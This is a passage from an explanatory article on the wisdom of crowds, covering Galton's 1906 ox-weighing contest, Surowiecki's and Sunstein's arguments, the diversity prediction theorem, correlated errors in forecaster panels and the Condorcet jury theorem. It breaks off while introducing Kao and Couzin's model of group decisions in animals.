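# The wisdom of crowds: how groups combine scattered judgements, and when the result is accurate

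## The claim and where it came from

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that combining many people's separate judgements can give an answer closer to the truth than most of those people gave, and sometimes closer than an expert would give. The crowd need not gather in one place, and can be a few hundred strangers guessing a weight, a studio audience voting on a quiz answer, or traders whose bets set a price. It needs only an aggregation rule, such as an average or a majority vote, to turn the many answers into one. The journalist James Surowiecki made the phrase popular with a book in 2004, but the story he opened with is almost a century older, and people still argue about what it showed.

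### Galton's ox

Late in 1906, a livestock show in Plymouth, in the west of England, ran a weight-judging competition. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it their guess of what an ox would weigh after it had been slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. Francis Galton, a statistician in his eighties, later borrowed the cards. He discarded thirteen of the roughly 800 as defective or illegible, leaving 787. The entrants included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle, and, Galton assumed, people relying on tips and hunches. He liked the material because the fee deterred jokers and the prizes gave everyone a reason to try.

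Galton ranked the guesses and took the median, the value with as many guesses above it as below. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%, and thought this result creditable to "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment".

Those figures are slightly wrong. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis checked Galton's worksheets in London and traced the error in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014). The organiser's letter gave the ox's weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 lb. Galton's draft miscopied this as 1,198, but gave the correct median of 1,208 and the correct gap of 11. The subtraction didn't work, and in the printed version the median was changed to 1,207 instead of the weight being corrected to 1,197. Galton seems never to have noticed, since he repeated the figures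 in his memoirs.

| | Published in 1907 | Galton's worksheets |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean guess | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Weight of the dressed ox | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb | 11 lb |
| Error of the mean | 1 lb | none |

The mean is the sum of the guesses divided by their number, and on the corrected figures it was exactly right. Only one of the 787 entrants did as well. The median was less accurate. Going by the percentiles Galton printed, roughly one entrant in ten came closer. Both were still impressively accurate given the scatter of the guesses, which had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or roughly how far a typical guess was from it). The mean's exact match was partly luck. Even if the entrants had no common tendency to guess high or low, chance alone would usually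 put the mean of 787 guesses with that much scatter about 2 lb out.

Galton had not given the mean in his article. A correspondent named Hooker worked out an approximate one from the printed table, and the physicist Oliver Lodge wrote privately to ask for it, according to the Wellcome Collection's archive entry *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph*. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, gave the mean as 1,197 but still preferred the median. His reasons were as much political as statistical. If people vote on a sum of money, a majority will reject any figure above the median as too high and any figure below it as too low. A single extreme estimate also barely changes the median, but it can greatly change the mean of a small group. Galton wanted juries to use the median to set damages, and councils to use it to set grants. He objected that an average gives voting power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness",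 a phrase quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's biography of him.

When Surowiecki retold the story, he used the mean and applied to it a remark about democratic judgement that Galton had made about the median. The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart accused him of getting the history wrong and said that Galton never calculated a mean. Surowiecki pointed to the letter in *Nature*, which his own notes cited, and they apologised; the whole exchange is in Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*. They still maintained, correctly, that Galton had always defended the median.

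The choice between the mean and the median affects what can be claimed for a crowd. The economist Bryan Caplan observed in Bet On It's *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* that a mean can be more accurate than every member of the crowd. The median of an odd number of guesses is always some member's guess, so it can't be more accurate than the best member's. Showing that a crowd's estimate can outdo its best member therefore requires the mean, or something like it, rather than the median Galton used.

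Perry-Coste (1907), a reader in Cornwall, made a more damaging complaint in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*. He wrote that these competitions were very popular in his part of the country, and he suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. Judging how much meat a living animal carries was part of their trade. Many of them probably entered often, compared notes and corrected their next guess. If so, Galton had measured the judgement of experts, which told him very little about voters.

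Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that some of the guesses were too wild, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. He admitted that he had no facts to test these arguments, and suggested that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation. In his 1908 memoirs, he conceded that practised judges of weight were surely more common in his crowd than people versed in politics are among voters. Nobody can now say what share of the 787 knew cattle. Surowiecki's description of them as "a diverse lot" may well be true, but it rests on Galton's inference.

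### Surowiecki's version

The title of Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* is a reply to Charles Mackay's *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, an 1841 chronicle of manias. The book also disputes the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who held in 1895 that a crowd is always intellectually inferior to a person alone. Surowiecki thinks Le Bon had it backwards. Under the right circumstances, he writes, groups are remarkably intelligent and "often smarter than the smartest people in them", even when most members are not especially well informed. A few pages later he makes a stronger claim, that looking for the one right expert is a serious mistake because a big and diverse enough group will, over time, decide better than any individual, however much that individual knows. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and much of the argument about the book comes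 from readers who have different claims in mind.

The right circumstances amount to four conditions:

- Diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts.
- Independence: the people around you do not determine your opinion.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism exists for turning private judgements into a collective one.

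Surowiecki argues that each guess contains some information and some error. If the group's members are diverse and don't copy each other, their errors point in different directions, so averaging cancels them and leaves the information. He recognizes that this requires the members to have some information to begin with. On the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the stock market singled out the contractor at fault, but it probably would not have done so if the traders had been children.

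He applies the idea to three kinds of problem. Cognition problems have a definite answer, now or later, such as how many new printers a company will sell in the next three months. He also includes questions where some answers are merely better than others, such as where to put a swimming pool. In coordination problems, each person has to adjust to what others do while they are all trying to do the same, as drivers do in heavy traffic. In cooperation problems, self-interest gives each person a reason to hold back, and his standard example is paying taxes. The explanation by cancelling errors covers only cognition problems, because it needs a true value for the average to approach, and drivers adjusting to one another have none.

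Surowiecki's best-known evidence comes from the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. A contestant stuck on a multiple-choice question could phone a friend, chosen beforehand as one of the cleverest people she knew, or poll the studio audience. The friends were right almost 65% of the time and the audiences 91%. Surowiecki says this evidence would not stand up to scientific scrutiny. Nobody knows how good the friends were. The friends and the audiences also didn't always answer the same questions, so the audiences may have had easier ones. He thinks that unlikely, but it is hard to see why, since contestants chose when to use each kind of help.

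An audience also has to want to help. A French audience got an easy astronomy question wrong. The Society Pages, a sociology website, draws on the writers Ori and Rom Brafman to attribute this to French ideas of fairness rather than ignorance of astronomy. In the contest Galton studied, the sixpenny entry fee and the prizes gave people a reason to guess well.

The classroom experiments are cleaner, though more modest. In the early 1920s the sociologist Hazel Knight asked her students to estimate the temperature of the room. Their average was 72.4 degrees, and the thermometer read 72. Surowiecki concedes that this is not very impressive, since classrooms are generally about that warm. Kate Gordon asked two hundred students to rank objects by weight. The group's combined ranking was 94% accurate, and only five students did better. The finance professor Jack Treynor showed a class a jar of 850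 jelly beans. The average guess was 871, and only one of the 56 students came closer.

Surowiecki concludes that the safest policy is to ask the group because, although someone usually beats it, that is a different person each time. He may be right about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, but the studies he cites don't appear to have followed the same people through many rounds, which would be needed to find out whether some of them are reliably better.

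Treynor also showed how to spoil the result. After collecting the guesses, he warned the whole class that there was air space at the top of the jar and that its walls were thinner than normal. According to Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking*, he gave these hints to produce a shared error, which averaging does not remove.

Surowiecki's introduction ends with the search for the American submarine *Scorpion*, which disappeared in the Atlantic in 1968. The search area was a circle twenty miles wide. John Craven, a naval officer, drew up scenarios for what might have happened and asked a team of mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men to bet separately on how likely each one was, with bottles of whisky as prizes. He then combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information. The navy found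 the wreck 220 yards from the spot he had calculated, which no member of the team had picked. The story is a strong case for pooling separate judgements, but it doesn't show that amateurs are better than specialists, because Craven's crowd was made up of experts. If Perry-Coste was right, so was Galton's.

### Sunstein's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed the book in *Mobbed up* (Sunstein, 2004), the summer it came out. He finds convincing its central point that groups can be wiser than most of their members, and sometimes wiser than all of them, but he complains that Surowiecki never adequately explains when. Surowiecki's introduction describes diversity, independence and decentralisation as necessary for a crowd to be wise, and his first chapter adds that a group that meets these conditions is likely to be accurate. Sunstein answers that these conditions are "neither necessary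 nor sufficient".

He starts with the problems that aren't about facts. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling asked law students at Yale where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way of arranging it. Almost all said noon, and more than half said the information booth at Grand Central Station. People who resemble each other and follow each other's lead will probably find this easier than a diverse, independent-minded crowd would.

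Sunstein argues that independence can do harm even on questions of fact. If a group contains a real authority, the others do best to listen, and those prone to error might do best to say nothing. Diversity doesn't help in itself either. As Surowiecki says, NASA suffered from too little dissent before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but adding members of the Flat Earth Society would not have improved its judgement.

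Sunstein also argues that the conditions are not sufficient. If Galton's crowd had been asked how many atoms the ox contained, he says, the median guess would have been worth very little. He asked some of his fellow law professors to guess the weight of the fuel used on a space shuttle. He gives the right answer as 4.6 million pounds and reports only that their average was "way off". For an average to be reliable, he says, the guesses must be better than random and must not lean systematically one way. A random group would probably give better advice on heart surgery than a random individual, but a heart surgeon would give better advice than the group. He faults Surowiecki for leaving out the Condorcet jury theorem, an old result on majority voting. It shows that large groups do worse than small ones if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

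Surowiecki could reply by pointing to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results and the prices have often beaten the polls, although many of the traders know little. Sunstein thinks such markets are a special case. People choose to take part, presumably because they believe they know something, and they can keep trading as they learn more. About 85% of the Iowa traders mostly hold their shares and accept prices that others have offered, while the other 15%, who trade often and post their own offers, seem to drive the forecast. Such a market can be accurate even when most of its traders aren't, which can't be expected of a plain average.

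The two men also disagree about voters, the subject Galton began with. Surowiecki declines to call democracy a way of finding correct answers, because political decisions have no agreed standard of right and wrong. Sunstein thinks he gives up on the idea too soon, because governments constantly act on their answers to factual questions, such as whether large deficits raise interest rates.

"Everything depends on what the relevant people know," Sunstein writes, and Surowiecki had partly conceded this with his example of the children. Galton's 787 entrants would have been just as diverse and independent if the question had been about atoms, but averaging their guesses would have given a worthless answer, so these conditions can't produce knowledge that nobody has. Yet the members of Craven's team had very little information, and their combined estimate was better than any of them could have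 made alone. It remains unclear how little the members can know before combining their judgements stops helping, and how much diversity, independence and decentralisation add once they know enough.

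## What counts as a wise crowd, and why averaging reduces error

Surowiecki and Sunstein disagreed about when crowds are wise, but the answer depends partly on what a crowd has to do to count as wise. Writers on the subject use at least five standards, often without saying which:

- The crowd beats its average member. Its error is smaller than the error to expect from a member picked at random.
- The crowd beats most of its members, so more than half of them were further from the truth.
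- The crowd beats its best member.
- The crowd comes close to the truth, however well or badly its members did.
- The crowd is well calibrated. This applies only to probabilities, and means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

An average can do well on one of the first four standards and badly on another. This is easy to miss in Galton's case, because his mean did about as well as possible on all four. In Sunstein's example of guessing the number of atoms in an ox, the average might have been nearer than most of the guesses and still wrong by a factor of a trillion. If a room full of economists were asked for last year's inflation rate, their average would be very close, but many of them would know the exact figure and beat it.

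A crowd can meet, or nearly meet, two of the standards through the choice of aggregation rule, whatever its members know. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, point out that the median always does at least as well as half the members. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further off, and the reverse holds if it lies below. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of the members, so matching the average member is no great achievement for a crowd, and what matters is how much better it does.

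*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) nevertheless uses this modest comparison, defining a crowd as wise if its average is likely to be closer to the truth than a randomly drawn member's judgement. This standard is sensible for anyone who has a list of opinions and doesn't know whose to trust.

Calibration takes a run of forecasts to check. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, though she never helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. He is slightly miscalibrated, since it rained every time he said 90%, but he is far more useful. The Brier score reflects this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better:

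- 30% every day: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- 90% on wet days, 10% on dry days: (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.01

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The guarantee for the mean comes from a short piece of algebra. Call one member's guess g, the mean of all the guesses m, and the true value T. The member's error splits into two parts, the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

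g − T = (g − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(g − T)² = (g − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(g − m)(m − T)

Now average this over all the members. The distance m − T is the same for everyone, and the distances g − m add up to zero, because the guesses above the mean exactly balance those below it. The last term therefore disappears, and the rest rearranges to

squared crowd error = average squared individual error − diversity

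Diversity here is the variance of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error can't exceed the average of its members' squared errors.

The social scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem in his 2007 book *The Difference*. Machine-learning researchers had known it since the mid-1990s as the "ambiguity decomposition", which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby. They wanted to know why averaging several models' outputs tends to work better than using one model. The proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) also covers weighted averages, as long as the same weights apply throughout.

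Take five people guessing a quantity whose true value is 100. Their mean is 104.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 576 |
| 95 | 25 | 81 |
| 105 | 25 | 1 |
| 110 | 100 | 36 |
| 130 | 900 | 676 |
| Average | 290 | 274 |

The mean is 4 too high, so its squared error is 4² = 16 = 290 − 274. The two closest members each missed by 5, so the mean is more accurate than any member's estimate.

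Suppose that the true value is 100, four people guess it exactly, and the fifth guesses 200. The mean is 120, and its squared error is 400, which is the average squared error of the guesses (2,000) minus their variance (1,600). The crowd has beaten its average member, as it must, but it has done worse than four of its five members. The median would have been exactly right. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) describes a similar case, a real forecast of US economic output on which 85% of the 39 economists came closer than their mean because four of them were wildly off.

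The identity also works for probabilities, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain the accuracy of teams of AI forecasters. If one forecaster says 60%, another says 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the diversity of the two forecasts. Averaging therefore guarantees a Brier score at least as good as the members' average score, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration.

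Reia and Fontanari stress that greater diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though diversity appears with a minus sign. Any change in the guesses can change the individual errors as well. Suppose the person who guessed 130 in the table had guessed 160. Diversity would rise from 274 to 730, but the average squared individual error would rise from 290 to 830, and the mean would be off by 10 rather than 4.

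*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* gives an example of two crowds of three people. The errors in the first crowd are +12, −14 and +3, and those in the second are 0, −2 and +1. Each crowd's mean estimate is a third of a unit from the truth, though the first crowd is about 75 times as diverse. If a crowd's wisdom is measured by how much more accurate it is than its average member, the first crowd is much wiser, but only because its members are much less accurate.

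More diversity lowers the crowd's error if the members stay as accurate individually. If two people both guess 110 when the truth is 100, their guesses have no diversity and their mean is off by 10. If one of them guesses 90 instead, each is still off by 10, but their mean is exactly right.

### Guesses on both sides of the truth

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, who study judgement, call it bracketing when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Their *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* shows why it matters. Suppose again that the truth is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 miss by 10 and 20, and their mean misses by 15, which is just the average of the two errors. Guesses of 90 and 120 also miss by 10 and 20, but their mean misses by only 5. Measured in plain distance, then, averaging two guesses gains nothing when both lie on the same side of the truth, and always gains something when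 they bracket it. (Squared error gives a small gain even without bracketing, because it penalises the larger miss more heavily.)

If two judges are each as likely to guess too high as too low, and their errors are independent, their guesses will fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time. The more positively correlated their errors are, the less often this will happen.

Many people assume that the average of a group's forecasts will be as far off as its members are on average. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about a five-person committee that forecast attendance at films. Its members' average errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 said 30. That is the largest its average error could be, and the error would be smaller if the forecasts ever fell on both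 sides of the true attendance, which is called bracketing. Larrick and Soll found the same mistake in several kinds of task, though it was less common when participants saw or assumed more bracketing.

The guarantee also depends on how the penalty grows with the error. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) explains that the mean beats a random member, on average, if the penalty function is convex, meaning roughly that each further step from the truth adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Distance and squared distance are both convex, but many real penalties aren't. Suppose a contest pays out only for guesses within 10 of the truth, which is 100, and two people guess 100 and 140. Picking one of their guesses at random wins half the time, while submitting their mean, 120, loses.

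### Errors that members share

The identity describes guesses that people have already made. Predicting how well a crowd will do requires some assumption about how its members' errors are related. Suppose that all n members tend to miss by the same amount in the same direction, which is their shared bias. Each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and any two members' random errors have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always err together. The expected squared error of the mean is then

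bias² + σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

Averaging does not change the bias, since the average of n equal amounts is that same amount. The second term is the variance of the averaged random errors. Squaring the sum of n errors produces n squares, averaging σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of one person's error with another's, averaging ρσ² each. The mean is the sum divided by n, so dividing the total by n² gives the variance.

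With σ at 60, close to the scatter of Galton's guesses, the typical size of the random part of the crowd's error is:

| Members | Random error if ρ = 0 | Random error if ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent members if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 5 | 27 | 36 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 27 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 27 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are worth about five independent ones, and the next 900 add almost nothing. The last column gives this equivalent number, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses to measure how much work a committee really does. It can't rise above 1/ρ, however large the crowd. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who state probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information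 from Dependent Sources*, had already shown more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

The benefit of adding people shrinks quickly in practice too. Soll asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, one person's guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to fifty. In an experiment in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, enlarging a crowd beyond 20 people made very little difference.

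As a crowd grows, even a moderate shared bias soon outweighs the random error in its average. If 100 people with independent random errors share a bias of 20, the typical error of their average is about 21, and recruiting a million more would only bring it down to 20. On a single question, nobody can tell a shared bias from correlated random errors, because either way the guesses cluster around the wrong value. Over many questions, a bias pushes the guesses the same way each time, so someone who notices it can correct for it, whereas correlated errors might push everyone too high on one question and too low on the next.

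The formula also shows when diversity is a good sign. For members with the same bias, the expected diversity is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. Diversity rises when individual guesses are noisier (a larger σ), which makes the crowd less accurate, and when errors are less correlated (a smaller ρ), which makes it more accurate. An observer who sees only that the guesses are widely spread can't tell which has happened.

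### A test on professional forecasters

The theory does not determine how often real crowds beat most or all of their members. Reia and Fontanari tried to measure this using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted US output, unemployment and other indicators every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes the results. The survey suits the purpose because it includes every forecast, not just the memorable ones, and because the economists don't see each other's answers.

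In 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts, the mean forecast beat every economist only 1.7% of the time and beat most of them 66.8% of the time. In the other third of cases, an economist picked at random had at least an even chance of doing as well as the mean.

For forecasts of output, a wider spread was associated with a larger crowd error, with a correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. This counts against the idea that disagreement is a sign of accuracy, but it is consistent with the theorem, because some quarters are harder to predict than others, and in those σ is larger. Reia and Fontanari also simulated crowds with no bias and independent errors, and found somewhat stronger correlations, between 0.37 and 0.44.

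Reia and Fontanari gave their simulated forecasters the same spread as the real ones, but centred their guesses on the true figure. The mean of the simulated crowd beat every member 16.3% of the time and most members 99.8% of the time. In 85% of the real cases, the economists' mean was further from the truth than such a crowd could plausibly produce. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the economists were biased. That may be right, but the test can't separate bias from correlated error. If an unforeseeable recession arrives, all the economists will be too optimistic, even if they have no lasting tendency to optimism. The simulated forecasters couldn't make that mistake, because their guesses were centred on the actual outcome, which was still in the future when the real economists made their forecasts.

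Siqueira Neto and Fontanari later extended the analysis to 15,455 sets of forecasts and 20 indicators. The crowd's forecast was off by about 20% on average, whether it was the mean or the median. An economist picked at random was off by 22%, and the one who turned out to be closest was off by 15%. A standard statistical extrapolation from past figures was off by 31%. The median was more accurate than every economist 2.6% of the time, and the mean 1.5% of the time.

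They also argue that errors don't cancel in the way the usual explanation requires, because lopsided sets of guesses were no less accurate than symmetrical ones. This is weak evidence, because lopsidedness describes how the guesses are spread around their own mean, and a symmetrical set can still be centred on the wrong figure.

Both papers attribute the fame of the wisdom of crowds to selective attention, because people remember successes such as the ox-weighing contest and forget the failures. Fontanari and a colleague had already argued this in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), after three classic guessing experiments. The crowd's estimate was off by 1.8% for the length of a paper strip, 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The best individual guess in each experiment was off by no more than about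 2%.

The charge is fair when applied to the famous stories. Nobody should expect a crowd to beat its best member or to land within 1% of the truth. But someone who needs a forecast has to choose an economist before knowing who will come closest. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate economist on its panel of about 50 over the previous six months. Mannes and colleagues report that in the next six months he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

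Mannes and colleagues tested the choice on the same Philadelphia survey, using six-month forecasts of six indicators. Averaging everyone's forecasts gave an error 21% smaller than the average economist's. Following whoever had done best in the previous round reduced the error by 15%, and following whoever had the best overall record reduced it by 10%. The 21% looks larger than the drop from 22% to 20% in Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's figures, probably in part because Mannes and colleagues scaled each error by the panel's average error, which keeps a few very large errors from dominating. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, averaging reduced the error by 37%, compared with 12% for following the latest best performer and 25% for following the best overall.

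Mannes and colleagues also paid 80 students to choose repeatedly among 11 economists' interest-rate forecasts. Over the 24 rounds, the panel's average was more accurate than all but three of the economists. Students whose only options were a single economist or the whole panel chose a single economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by taking the average every round. *When is a crowd wise?* similarly finds in theory that, even if judgements are biased and correlated, someone has to pick out a highly skilled judge almost every time to do better than the average.

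The best evidence against selective attention as a full explanation comes from Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. They put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to about 1,700 people online. Student helpers had drawn the questions at random from larger collections, which left little room for choosing questions that favoured the crowd. When people saw nobody else's answers, the crowd's answer ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individual answers on numerical questions and at the 60th on multiple-choice ones. These modest results are not far from what Reia and Fontanari found. But over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd ranked at about the 86th percentile, because it was seldom excellent but fairly good on nearly every question, while people who did well on one question often did badly on the next.

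This supports Surowiecki's claim that the person who beats the group usually changes each time, but not for every subject. When people guessed the retail prices of products, few were consistently good, and the crowd ranked 32 percentile points higher over the whole set of questions than on single questions. When they guessed the populations of countries, some people did consistently well, and the crowd's rank rose by only 13 points.

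When some members of a group are reliably better judges, averaging only a few of the best can be more accurate than averaging everyone. In the Philadelphia survey, Mannes and colleagues found that the mean of the three economists who had done best in the previous round had an error 25% smaller than the average economist's, compared with 21% for the mean of the whole panel.

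## Knowledge: why members must be right more often than wrong

Sunstein faulted Surowiecki for leaving out the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows exactly how much a crowd's members need to know when they vote between two answers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. Suppose every member has the same competence, or probability of choosing the correct answer, and the votes are statistically independent, so that one member's mistake gives no clue to another's. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty if competence is above one half, but falls toward zero if competence is below one half.

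Three members with a competence of 0.6 are enough to show how this works. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Competence | 1 member | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
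| 0.51 | 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

In a large group, the share of correct votes settles close to the members' competence, much as the share of heads in many tosses of a biased coin settles close to the coin's chance of landing heads. If the members' competence is 60%, the share of correct votes will hardly ever fall below half.

The bottom row shows how voting differs from averaging. The squared error of a group's mean guess is never larger than the average squared error of its members, however badly they guess. A majority vote, however, can be right less often than the individual voters. At a competence of 0.4, a member chosen at random is right 40% of the time, while the majority of 101 members is right 2% of the time.

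In a huge group, members need to be right only slightly more often than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters each had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion votes. Political theorists use the theorem to defend democracy, but no real electorate is anywhere near this reliable on matters of fact, so Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that something must be wrong with the theorem's premises.

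### Misleading questions and shared evidence

The case for assuming that members are competent is strongest over many questions. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that most criminal cases don't mislead the judges who hear them, so a typical judge is right more often than wrong. He adds that a person who noticed she was usually wrong could reverse her answers. This second argument requires people to learn whether their answers were right, and judges seldom find out for certain whether a defendant was guilty.

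Neither argument justifies assuming competence on a particular case. An innocent defendant may confess in court to protect the real murderer, and most judges will then convict him. An observer can predict from the strong evidence of guilt that nearly every judge will vote to convict, but he can conclude only that their competence on the case is close to either 1 or 0. To find out which, he would have to know whether the defendant is guilty, which the vote was supposed to settle.

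Independence here means statistical independence, which is easily confused with the weaker condition of causal independence. A secret ballot makes votes causally independent, since nobody sees how anyone else has voted, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they can still be statistically dependent. Social influence can correlate people's errors, but so can reading the same reports, training in the same methods or sitting in the same overheated room, even among people who never meet.

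Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them confer. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will make the same mistake. The same will happen if they all interpret accurate figures using the same bad theory, and in either case consulting more advisers adds very little.

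In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) work out how far shared evidence limits a jury's accuracy. In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and jurors see only that evidence. Extra jurors make it more likely that the majority reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, but they bring no new evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, the limit is 90%. Depending on how much certainty the law demands, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

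Dietrich argues that the theorem's assumptions of competence and independence cannot be justified together. He accepts that votes become independent once we hold fixed everything the voters share, such as the evidence, the theory and the room temperature, so that only private matters like who slept badly can vary. But this means considering a single question, and on a single question nobody can know that competence is above one half. If we let the question vary, competence becomes a reasonable assumption again, but the shared circumstances vary too, and the votes are correlated. If 99 judges out of 100 turned out to have been wrong about a case, anyone would bet that the next judge was wrong as well. Defenders of the theorem tend to think of many cases when they justify competence and of one case when they justify independence.

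He and Spiekermann later proposed a repair that keeps independence for each question but weakens the assumption about competence. It isn't enough to assume that members are right more than half the time on average. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are hard, with a competence of 0.49. One member is right 74% of the time. A huge group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, because 0.49 is so close to one half. A group of 101 members is right about 71% of the time, and a group of 10,001 about 51%.

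Their replacement assumption is a tendency to competence. Competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, so that 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as common as 0.1. Under this assumption, a larger group is never less accurate than a smaller one. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half, rather than certainty. If competence is above one half on 80% of questions and below it on the rest, the limit is 80%.

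This theorem is much easier to believe than Condorcet's, but its premise is still demanding. Suppose members have a competence of 0.9 on four questions out of five and 0.3 on the fifth. Most people would call them competent, but they fail the condition because a competence of 0.3 sometimes occurs and a competence of 0.7 never does. One such member is right 78% of the time. A group of five, which is the best size, is right 83% of the time, and a huge group 80%.

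The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe. As Dietrich recounts, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voting this way can be irrational even when all the voters want the correct verdict. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, and a tie is itself evidence about which verdict is correct.

Suppose three jurors each privately see a different clue, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each clue looks incriminating 90% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if he is innocent. A juror who sees an incriminating clue should put the chance of guilt at 69%. But if the other two vote as their clues suggest, her vote matters only when they disagree, with one having seen an incriminating clue and the other an exonerating one. An incriminating clue favours guilt by 9 to 4, and an exonerating one favours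 innocence by 6 to 1, so the three clues together put the chance of guilt at only 46%. She should therefore vote to acquit, even though her own clue suggests guilt. If all the jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reflect what they saw. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the problem is usually mild, because a tie is very unlikely in a large group and people who care even slightly about voting honestly will do so.

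### A cue that everyone shares

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, reached a similar conclusion about group size in animals. In their model, a group chooses by majority between two options, such as two patches of food. Members have two cues. Each member samples the first cue separately, and it is right with probability r_L (L for low correlation). The second cue looks the same to everyone, as a landmark does, and is right with probability r_H (H for high correlation). Each member follows the first cue with probability p and otherwise follows the second.

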